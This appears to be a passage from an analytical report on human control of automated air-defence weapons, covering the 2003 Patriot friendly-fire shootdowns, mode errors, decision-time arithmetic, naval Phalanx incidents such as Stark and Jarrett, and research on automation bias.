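| Semi-automatic | Ready | One: authorise the shot | None |
| Automatic | Standby | One: ready a launcher | Fires |
| Automatic | Ready | None | None, since the battery is already free to fire |

The battery fires without further human action only when it is in automatic mode and its launchers are ready. In semi-automatic mode, it still needs authorisation to fire after the order to make the launchers ready, but in automatic mode the same order is enough for it to fire. Anyone filling in the last column before 2 April would have had to write "fires" next to this order, even though it sounds like preparation.

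Counting human acts isn't enough to spot this, because a semi-automatic battery with ready launchers and an automatic battery on standby are each one act away from firing. The commanders who chose standby could reasonably have thought it as safe as semi-automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, however, the operator authorises a shot at one track and knows that a missile will follow. Making a launcher ready in automatic mode lets the battery fire at whatever the computer has selected, and at anything it selects later, until somebody reverses the order. By leaving the batteries in automatic mode, the commanders had turned a routine status order into consent to fire without changing the order's name.

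The table also shows that a battery can leave standby safely by switching to semi-automatic mode before making its launchers ready. If it makes the launchers ready first, it passes through the state in which it fires by itself, and a second or two in that state is enough for it to fire. The safe order would have needed no new software in 2003, but a real ballistic missile might have got through, because semi-automatic mode gives the crew too little help against one.

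A complete table needs more rows, because Patriot's mode can differ by type of target. The batteries on 2 April were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. The row that applies therefore depends on how the computer classifies the track, so a wrong classification can remove the need for human consent.

This weakens a rule that the Army adopted later. According to Brookings, an Army manual in force about 17 years after the shootdowns allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly ones. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used automatic. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have protected White or the Tornado's crew, because the computer had classified both jets as missiles.

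### Mode error

Psychologists had been writing about mode errors for about twenty years. A common one in the early 1980s was typing a sentence into a text editor that was in command mode, so that the editor treated the letters as commands and deleted text. Donald Norman, in *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983), recommended avoiding modes where possible. Where modes were needed, he wanted designers to mark each one distinctly and use different commands in each, so that a command issued in the wrong mode would do no harm.

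Nadine Sarter and David Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), extended the idea to supervisory control, chiefly in airliners. They argued that a mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. A likely example is the 1992 crash of an A320 airliner into a mountain near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. One leading explanation is that the pilots entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

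Sarter and Woods also pointed out that automation had added a new form of mode error. In older equipment, a mode error usually meant doing the wrong thing. When a machine acts for long periods without instructions, people can also fail to stop something because they don't realise the machine has started it.

The events of 2 April fit both descriptions. The order was right for a semi-automatic battery, but the batteries were in automatic mode. Nobody then aborted the missiles in flight, and an Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for that omission. Hawley thinks that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what the order would do in that mode. Displaying the mode helps an officer who doesn't know it, but one who knows the mode and forgets its consequences needs a command that can't fire a missile by accident.

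The tactical director also had a harder job than a pilot, who can check the autopilot's mode on the instrument panel. The director gave orders to batteries in other places, each with its own console, and each could have been in a different mode.

### Separating arming from consent

The most direct remedy is to have two commands with separate effects. "Ready" would prepare the launchers and do nothing else, whatever the mode. A second command, such as "engage", would release a shot and name the track. When a battery in automatic mode came off standby, its software would not fire on a target it had already selected until someone gave the second command. Under this arrangement, the order of 2 April would have readied the launchers and displayed a prompt asking whether to fire.

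Approving each target separately takes time. In a hypothetical attack where ten missiles all need an interceptor within 20 seconds, a single operator who takes five seconds per approval can approve only four. Hawley, though critical of automatic mode, warns that people who involve themselves too closely in responding to a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. A designer could reduce the problem by letting one "engage" command cover a group, such as all ballistic missiles approaching from the north over the next ten minutes. The command would also cover any false detection of a missile from the north, but the person giving it would know that it released weapons.

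The F/A-18 case can obscure the limits of consent. On the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew that shot down the Tornado consented, so separate commands wouldn't have saved the jet. In an analysis of autonomy and past military operations, CNA (2018) criticised a widespread belief that human control over the trigger pull would cure the risks of autonomous weapons.

### Showing the mode at every level of command

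Both the people who give orders and the people who carry them out need to see which mode a battery is in. A battalion's screen could list each battery with its mode for each type of target, the status of its launchers, and what the next order would do, in words that are hard to misread, such as "READY WILL FIRE".

Such a screen depends on communications that Patriot units didn't always have. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" and that even its link to its own battalion was sometimes weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a relayed radio. If the link fails and the screen still shows "semi-automatic" from ten minutes earlier, the director may be worse off than with no screen. The display would therefore have to show the age of its information and go blank when that information is too old.

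Crews can do a simpler version by voice. Before obeying an order to make launchers ready, the battery would report its mode and the expected result, such as "automatic, target selected, ready will fire", and wait for confirmation. This works over a bad radio, and it would have given the tactical director a chance to catch the mistake. But it adds an exchange to every such order during an attack, and tired crews may start to recite the words without listening.

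### More places to intervene

Designers could also add what Hawley calls "decision leverage points" to the all-or-none automatic mode he criticises. The Tornado inquiry suggests what some of these might be. The Ministry of Defence reports the board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. A setting could have let the commander adjust those criteria. The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. A "fire as late as possible" setting would have allowed more time for this.

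Tighter criteria can fail to identify a weapon that nobody knew the enemy had, and waiting gives up the chance to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses. Those risks are worth accepting when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, but less so when missiles are arriving in large numbers. The Defense Science Board similarly judged Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war that took place. It recommended more operator control over major system actions, and the changes to software, displays and training needed to support it.

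Every new control also adds states. Two settings with two positions each make the four states in the table. Five such settings make 32, and ten make 1,024, more than any crew will remember. Extra controls can therefore cause the kind of mode error they are supposed to prevent. A designer should add only those that crews will use often enough to remember, and should lock out combinations that nobody needs. Automatic mode with launchers on standby is a good candidate, unless the designer has already changed "ready" so that it can no longer cause firing.

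### Approval from higher up

Commanders responded to the second shootdown by taking the decision to fire away from the batteries. They barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Hawley adds that the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. From then on, a battery could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

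This policy made it clear who could authorise firing. It also addressed the Tornado problem, because a computer's label could no longer give a crew permission to fire. The Air Force also had a better idea of where its own aircraft were. But the policy left very little time for missile defence. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile. In that time, a radar has to detect the missile, the crew has to send a request to the Air Force, and the Air Force has to assess it and reply early enough for an interceptor to reach the missile. Hawley judged that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of combat. No Patriot fired again in that phase of the war. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles for it to stop, so the policy was not tested against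 one. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army later tried a compromise. In a 2006 test, it put a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the rooms from which crews fight Navy warships, into the battalion's command post. Hawley explains that the centre would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van, and had to prove that it could give a better picture of the air in time. During the test, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. This shows that moving the decision to a room with more information isn't enough if the tracks that reach it are wrong. It doesn't show that the centre was a bad idea, because the crews had arrived poorly trained and the links between units still dropped out.

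## Checking whether the operator has time to stop a shot

A crew can know what each command does and still have no time to give one. The Air Force's approval rule for Patriot had this problem with ballistic missiles. A designer can check for a lack of time with simple arithmetic, using figures any weapons programme should already have.

The calculation starts from the last useful intercept, which is the closest point to the ship or base at which destroying an incoming missile still protects it. The designer works out how long the missile takes to fly from where the radar detects it to that point. From this the designer subtracts the interceptor's flight time to the same point and the system's reaction time, which covers steps such as forming a track and getting the interceptor out of its launcher. What remains is the time for human judgement:

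time for judgement = (D − R) / v − R / u − S

Here D is the distance at detection, R is the distance of the last useful intercept, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed and S is the system's reaction time.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile at 25 km. This distance is realistic because the curve of the earth hides such a missile from a radar 20 metres up until it is less than about 30 km away. The ship has to intercept the missile at least 5 km away, its interceptor averages 800 metres per second, and the system takes five seconds to react.

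| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 25 km to 5 km | 66.7 s | 22.2 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 6.3 s | 6.3 s |
| System reaction | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for human judgement | about 55 s | about 11 s |

The second missile is three times as fast as the first, but it leaves the crew only a fifth of the time, because the interceptor and the computer take equally long in both cases. A missile travelling at about 1,780 metres per second would leave the crew no time. A crew that needs 12 seconds to check a track and respond would be a second late against the faster missile, though it would have plenty of time against the slower one. Each extra kilometre of radar detection range adds only 3.3 seconds against the slower missile and 1.1 seconds against the faster one.

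A commander who wants a second shot in case the first misses has even less time to decide. If the crew takes three seconds to see that the first interceptor missed and launch another, the first attempt has to happen farther from the ship. That leaves about 43 seconds for judgement against the slower missile. Against the faster one, a second attempt is impossible even if the computer launches the first interceptor without human approval.

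These figures also assume that people are at their consoles and the weapon is ready. If it takes 30 seconds for someone to sit down at an empty console and bring the weapon out of standby, only 25 of the 55 seconds remain and the ship can't stop the faster missile. An assessor should therefore measure the reaction time on an ordinary night watch, not in a demonstration.

### When the time runs out

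Many operators won't finish judging a track in 11 seconds. If they run out of time, a ship that needs their consent to fire will hold fire even against a real missile, while a ship that fires unless they veto the shot will fire even at a friendly jet.

A veto system can also give the operator less time than the calculation suggests. If the system needs the operator's consent to fire, the operator can use all 11 seconds. But a computer in automatic mode may launch as soon as it can, which in this example is about five seconds after detection. After launch, the operator can only abort the interceptor in flight, if its design allows that. An assessor who is told that the operator has 11 seconds to veto a shot should ask whether the computer waits that long before firing.

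Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends partly on how long the failure lasts before a person corrects it. This delay matters for guns because nobody can abort a shell once it is fired. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry against missiles, fires about 3,000 rounds a minute. If it fires at the wrong target and the operator takes four seconds to stop it, it will have fired about 200 rounds.

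### Which mistake costs more

When nobody has time to judge, the designer has to choose in advance between a system that fires and one that doesn't. The better choice is the one with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the track is a real threat, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful shot and C_miss the cost of a missed threat. Firing does harm only if the track isn't a threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire does harm only if the track is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is justified when

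p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

When a warship patrols under an airline route in peacetime, a wrongful shot might kill 250 passengers and a missile hit might kill 40 sailors. Counting only deaths, firing is justified only if p, the probability that the track is a missile, is above 250/290, or 86 per cent. In a war zone that airliners have left, a wrongful shot would probably kill the two people in a friendly jet, while a hit on a crowded ship might kill 200, so the threshold is 2/202, or about 1 per cent. If 60 per cent of the tracks that the computer labels as missiles really are missiles, the ship should require the operator's consent to fire on the peacetime patrol and give the operator only a veto in the war, although the weapon and its computer are the same. In practice the case for consent in peacetime is even stronger, because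 real missiles are so rare that most of the computer's alarms will be false.

Interceptors often miss, but if they hit friendly aircraft and enemy missiles equally often, the threshold stays the same because both expected losses shrink by the same proportion. If an airliner is twice as likely to be hit as a missile, the peacetime threshold rises from 86 to 93 per cent.

The risk of holding fire also depends on what other defences remain. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a Los Angeles Times graphic published during the 1991 Gulf War, shows the Phalanx gun as the last line of defence, at a distance of one mile. Holding fire farther out is less risky because the gun may still stop a missile that gets past the outer layers. The case for automatic fire is strongest for the gun itself because there is no other defence after it.

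Counting deaths is a crude measure of harm, since a wrongful shot can start a war and a missile can sink a ship that a whole fleet depends on. Someone senior should therefore decide how to weigh these harms before the ship sails, because a lieutenant with 11 seconds left can't. The probability is also easy to get wrong. During an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces in December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook a jet returning to its own aircraft carrier for an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Within about a minute the ship fired at two friendly jets and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A low threshold does little to protect friendly aircraft if the crew already believes they are missiles.

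### Making the decision in advance

An Exocet, a French anti-ship missile that flies at about 600 miles an hour, covers the last mile to a ship in six seconds. The ship's Phalanx gun has to aim and hit it in that time, so asking an operator to approve the shot would be pointless. A person has to decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic, what kinds of object it may fire at, in which directions and for how long.

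Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. If there is no time to correct it, control depends entirely on prediction, so a commander who switches on an automatic gun without knowing what will trigger it has very little control over it, regardless of rank.

The same threshold applies to a period of time instead of a single track. The commander has to estimate p, the share of objects meeting the gun's criteria in the next hour that will be missiles. If the commander expects one missile and three friendly aircraft to meet the criteria, p is 25 per cent. That is high enough to justify automatic fire under the wartime threshold above, but far too low under the peacetime one. Narrower criteria raise p by excluding friendly aircraft, so they can make automatic fire acceptable.

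### Jarrett and Missouri

On 25 February 1991, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces near Kuwait, with the frigate Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that lures missiles away from a ship. According to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode when it "malfunctioned" and fired a burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through the thin upper metal and a guest berth, but no one was hurt.

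The Department of Defense's *TAB F* describes the same event as an accidental discharge of four or five shells. Four shells hit a ship miles away, which is unlikely if only four or five were fired, so the burst was probably longer.

Accounts also differ on whether there was a real threat. The Department of Defense places the burst during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false missile alarm. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a missile. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's gun, already set to engage automatically, fired at the chaff. TWZ's version is more detailed and distinguishes the two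 alarms, so it is probably more accurate about the order of events.

This was a boundary failure. Nobody chose to fire at the chaff, and the gun was set to fire without an operator's approval. Nothing suggests that Jarrett's crew was confused about the mode, but they had let the gun fire by itself while a friendly ship lay behind something that resembled a target. Chaff can endanger the ship that launches it if a nearby gun fires at it, and Missouri's crew launched it near Jarrett's automatic gun, perhaps without knowing how that gun was set.

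Limits set in advance could have prevented the burst, although each has a drawback. The most obvious is a no-fire sector towards Missouri. At two and a half miles, a ship of Missouri's length takes up only about four degrees of the horizon, so the crew could have blocked 20 degrees and left the gun free to fire in the rest. But the gun could not then have stopped a missile coming from Missouri's direction, and someone would have had to move the sector whenever either ship turned. The sector would also have had to cover friendly ships well beyond the Phalanx's effective range of about a mile, because its rounds damaged a ship at more than twice that distance.

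Limiting the type of target might also have worked. In 1987 an unnamed source told reporters that operators could program the Phalanx to look only for certain things, such as objects moving at the speed of a rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a minimum speed should have excluded it. If Jarrett's crew had set such a limit and the gun fired anyway, it malfunctioned, but if they hadn't, it may have fired within its settings.

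A time limit on automatic mode would have made someone reconsider whether the threat still justified automatic fire. The timer should alert the crew rather than silently turn the gun off. If the crew wrongly believes the gun is still in automatic mode, that is also a mode error, and it leaves the ship undefended.

### Yugiri

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder attack jet with a Phalanx on 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship's gunners. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up.

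Japan's Defense Agency found that the gunnery officer ordered the ship to fire before anyone had contacted the American plane to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency faulted the captain for failing to notice the mistake. In early reports, a Japanese official had suggested a mechanical failure, and Japanese defence officials had said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it couldn't shoot down the plane, according to the same newspaper's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

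TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* explains that the exercise depended on the crew identifying the jet first and then finding and engaging the target behind it. The crew's margin for error depended on the length of the tow cable, which the two navies disagreed about. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind the jet by the American figure and about half a second behind it by the Japanese one. A careful crew could have waited for the jet to pass if the gap was 23 seconds, but a half-second gap would have made the exercise reckless however well the crew behaved.

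According to the official finding, the gunnery officer had to give the order, knew it was an order to fire and gave it too early, so this wasn't a boundary failure. A clearer mode display or a stricter consent rule wouldn't have helped, because a human had already consented. A procedure that physically blocked the gun until the pilot confirmed that the jet was clear could have prevented the accident. The early remark about programming raises the possibility that people expected the gun not to hit the jet and so checked less carefully, but the investigators' published finding doesn't mention this.

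### Stark

Holding fire can also kill people. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The Navy's formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released in response to a records request, found that Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Its Phalanx was still on standby when the first missile hit.

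Stark had more time than the ship in the worked example. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* gives a timeline of the evening. An American radar plane reported the jet at 8 p.m., and Stark's own radar found it 70 miles away at 8:58. At 9:02 the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning, and the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's combat information centre, answered "No, wait." At 9:05 the jet turned towards Stark from 32.5 nautical miles away, and the people in the centre missed the turn. The jet launched its first missile at 9:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away, and the missile hit at 9:09.

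An Exocet takes about two and a half minutes to cover 22.5 nautical miles, which fits those times fairly well. The crew therefore had about four minutes after the jet's turn, and more than two after the launch, to switch the gun to automatic. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he had no warning of the missile until a lookout saw it with only a few seconds left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. These accounts can both be true, because the radar could have shown a threat before anyone recognised it.

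The crew lost those minutes through ordinary lapses. Two weapons posts in the combat information centre were empty, one because a technician had left on personal business. The operator of the missile-radar detector had silenced its alarm because it was triggered too easily. The lookout saw the launch, but the crew at first thought it was something on the surface. Brindel said he was in the command centre during the attack, but the Navy's investigation found that he was in his cabin until the first missile hit.

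Brindel also said the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. This was sensible while an attack looked unlikely. The Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, and neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked an American warship, so the chance that any one Iraqi jet would attack Stark looked like less than 1 per cent. Weighing one pilot's life against those of 37 sailors gives a threshold for firing of 1/38, or just under 3 per cent, and the political damage from shooting down a jet from a country that was almost an ally would push it higher. The crew was therefore right not to treat the jet as an enemy at 8 p.m., but the chance of an attack was much higher after the jet's radar had locked on and the jet had turned towards the ship.

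Besides shooting at the jet, the crew had the option of switching the Phalanx gun to automatic. The Phalanx defends a zone of about one mile, and the crew expected the jet to pass several miles away. In automatic mode, the gun would have posed little danger to a jet that flew where they expected, and would mainly have endangered anything that came very close very fast.

Preparing to fire does almost no harm if the threat turns out not to be real. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the American destroyer Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. If he had been harmless, the crew would have lost a few minutes' work. Under the threshold rule, steps like these are worth taking even when an attack is very unlikely.

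The Stark's crew failed to act, and the ship's combat system didn't fire unless somebody told it to. Their authority was clear enough, since the Navy's investigators found that the rules of engagement allowed the ship to defend itself before it was hit. The investigators blamed leadership and readiness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, they concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". Brindel, the ship's captain, disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted deficiencies in the watch but said that the radars and electronics hadn't worked as advertised.

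Automatic mode would have given the ship a chance even if nobody recognised the attack in time, but it might not have been enough. The missiles came from near the edge of the arc the Phalanx could cover, so the crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well, and the gun was overdue for a calibration check.

### Many missiles at once

The argument for automatic fire is stronger when missiles arrive together. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, says air and missile defence is becoming more automated because humans can't react quickly enough to a saturation attack, one with more missiles than the defenders can handle in the time available. At 12 seconds per target, the crew in the worked example could clear only four of the slower missiles, so an attacker who knows this will send five. The attacker can enlarge the attack one missile at a time,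 whereas the defender needs another trained operator for every four or five missiles. Extra operators don't help against the faster missiles, because no operator would finish in time.

The threshold rule supports the same conclusion. Twenty fast, low tracks heading for a ship at once are very unlikely to be friendly jets, so p is high. Holding fire is also very dangerous, because the later defences will be busy too. Requiring consent for each shot is hard to defend under those conditions.

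This is a strong argument for automatic fire during a saturation attack, but a weaker one for leaving a weapon in automatic mode all month in case one comes. Friendly jets may also be in the air during an attack, as they were around Gettysburg. An enemy can send cheap decoys to exploit automatic fire, and Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon could, at worst, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Limiting how many shots the weapon may take before someone renews its permission would reduce that risk, but if the limit is too low, the weapon will stop firing in the middle of a real attack.

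Switching to automatic also takes time. By Brindel's account, his crew was switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first Exocet struck. A ship that uses automatic fire only in emergencies therefore needs a signal to switch that comes minutes before the missiles arrive, such as a jet's radar locking on, and a watch officer who is allowed to make the switch without first finding the captain.

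## Estimating how far operators will over-rely on the machine

An operator with 55 seconds to judge a track may spend them on another task, or glance at the on-screen label and press the button. Anyone assessing a weapon therefore needs to estimate what share of the machine's mistakes its crew will catch. This share matters as much as the accuracy of the classifier, the software that labels tracks.

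Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier detects 99 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, so it raises about 10 true alerts and 20 false ones. It classifies about 98 per cent of the tracks correctly, but about two in three of its alerts are false. An operator who has heard that it is "98 per cent accurate" could easily assume that an alert is 98 per cent likely to be true.

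If the machine raises about 20 false alerts, an operator who catches 80 per cent of them lets about 4 through. An operator who catches 30 per cent lets about 14 through, so the same weapon fires on ten more friendly or civilian aircraft. If only one object in 1,000 is hostile, there are still about 20 false alerts but only one true alert.

### What happens when the machine is usually right

The best-known experiment on complacency found that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when its performance never changes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage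 of malfunctions it detected, stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. An assessor who watches an operator do nothing except monitor tracks may therefore overestimate how well the operator will detect failures on a real watch, when they may also be answering the radio and keeping a log.

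*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who didn't. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map.

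Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Psychologists call these errors of omission, because people fail to act when the machine does not alert them. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which are errors of commission. Only one person followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

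These students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. A questionnaire asking whether a crew trusts its system could therefore miss over-reliance completely, because people can rate a machine poorly and still follow its instructions.

The aided group got about 89 of the 100 events right, and the unaided group about 84. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design, but these scores are less one-sided than that suggests. The published abstract states that the unaided group did better, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

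The NASA report's figures imply that the aid prevented about 11 mistakes per student on ordinary events and added about 6 on events where it failed. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the aid helped overall. If a mistake caused by the aid is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the students were better off without it. In air defence, following a wrong label can kill a friendly crew, so the ratio could easily be higher.

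### Why experts are affected too

Trained people make these errors as well. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

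The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. Operators have limited attention, and several tasks compete for it. Checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error, so they gradually check less and turn to work where their attention makes a visible difference. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which seems to justify checking less. When the machine does make a mistake, they either haven't looked at the evidence that contradicts it or have looked without taking it in.

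This account helps explain why experience offers limited protection. A veteran has seen the machine be right thousands of times and so is more used to not checking it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. They also cite a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong computer advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Experience may help people recognise bad advice when they examine it, but do little to make them check when the machine gives no alert.

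Insiders can also over-rely on a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the president of Tesla tried the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. It also mentions evidence that drivers who first use a more capable system carry their trust over to less capable ones. An operator who moves from a new weapons battery to an older one could do the same.

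The attention account is probably incomplete. Competing tasks accounted for the difference in the 1993 experiment, but Jovchevski and colleagues report a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single-task medical work, such as looking for cancer in a scan. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can hide the variety of mechanisms behind these errors and lead to ineffective remedies. An operator who misses a track because the machine gave no alert may never have thought about the machine.

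### Weak and strong automation bias

Mary Cummings, who studied how operators redirect cruise missiles in flight, defined automation bias in 2004 as accepting a computer's solution as correct and then ignoring contradictory information or not searching for it. Operators are prone to this when retargeting missiles because a computer can compare the available missiles and targets much faster than a person. Jovchevski and colleagues separate the two kinds of behaviour in her definition. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking evidence they could easily have consulted. In strong automation bias, they look at the contradictory evidence and follow the machine anyway.

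They illustrate weak bias with a study of 120 final-year medical students who prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

For strong bias, they use an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own judgement for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure didn't make them follow bad advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

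A sceptic could reply that deferring to a better judge isn't a bias. For example, suppose an operator is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the machine is right about 83 per cent of the time:

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

An operator who knows only that a system usually works should defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-reliance depends on whether trust exceeds the system's actual reliability, regardless of how confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few applicants like the one in front of him, but he defers to it because it usually works. He ignores a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

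The answer is convincing for the loan officer, but less so for the pathologists. A person who defers to a good machine will sometimes be wrong, so one bad outcome doesn't prove excessive trust. The battery with 20 false alerts is a clearer case of excessive trust. Its classifier classifies 98 per cent of tracks correctly, but only a third of its alerts are correct, so an operator who accepts every alert because of its general accuracy is trusting it too much.

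Jovchevski and colleagues also count the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as automation bias. This is doubtful for the Tornado, because their definition requires contradicting evidence that the operator could have recognised with reasonable effort, and the isolated Patriot crew had little such evidence. If CNA's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the operator's unexamined approval was weak bias.

An assessor can separate the two types by recording what operators looked at before they made a mistake. If they never opened the track's flight data, the designer needs to make sure they see it. If they read the data and still accepted the label, showing them more of it will probably help little, and they may need to know when the classifier tends to fail.

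### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject advice that they should take, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still performed better than they did. The crew of a weapon that gives two false alerts for every true one will see many mistakes and may silence the alarm, as an operator on the Stark did.

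Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give a deadlier example in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust may not have been the cause, since people under that much stress can misread a correct display whether or not they trust the machine.

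Explanations can also push trust too high. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. An operator who is told why a classifier confuses jets with missiles could therefore become more willing to believe its output.

An assessor needs to know how many true alerts an operator rejects as well as how many false ones, because an operator can catch every false alert by rejecting everything. The next table uses the earlier example of a battery with about 10 true and 20 false alerts, with hypothetical rejection rates for three operators. The results are converted into deaths using the figures from the earlier threshold examples. In the war zone, a wrongful shot counts as 2 deaths and a missed threat as 200. Under the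 airline route, a wrongful shot counts as 250 deaths and a missed threat as 40.

| Operator | False alerts rejected | True alerts rejected | Wrongful shots | Threats let through | Deaths, war zone | Deaths, airline route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 4 | 1 | about 210 | about 1,030 |
| Over-reliant | 30% | 2% | 14 | 0.2 | about 70 | about 3,470 |
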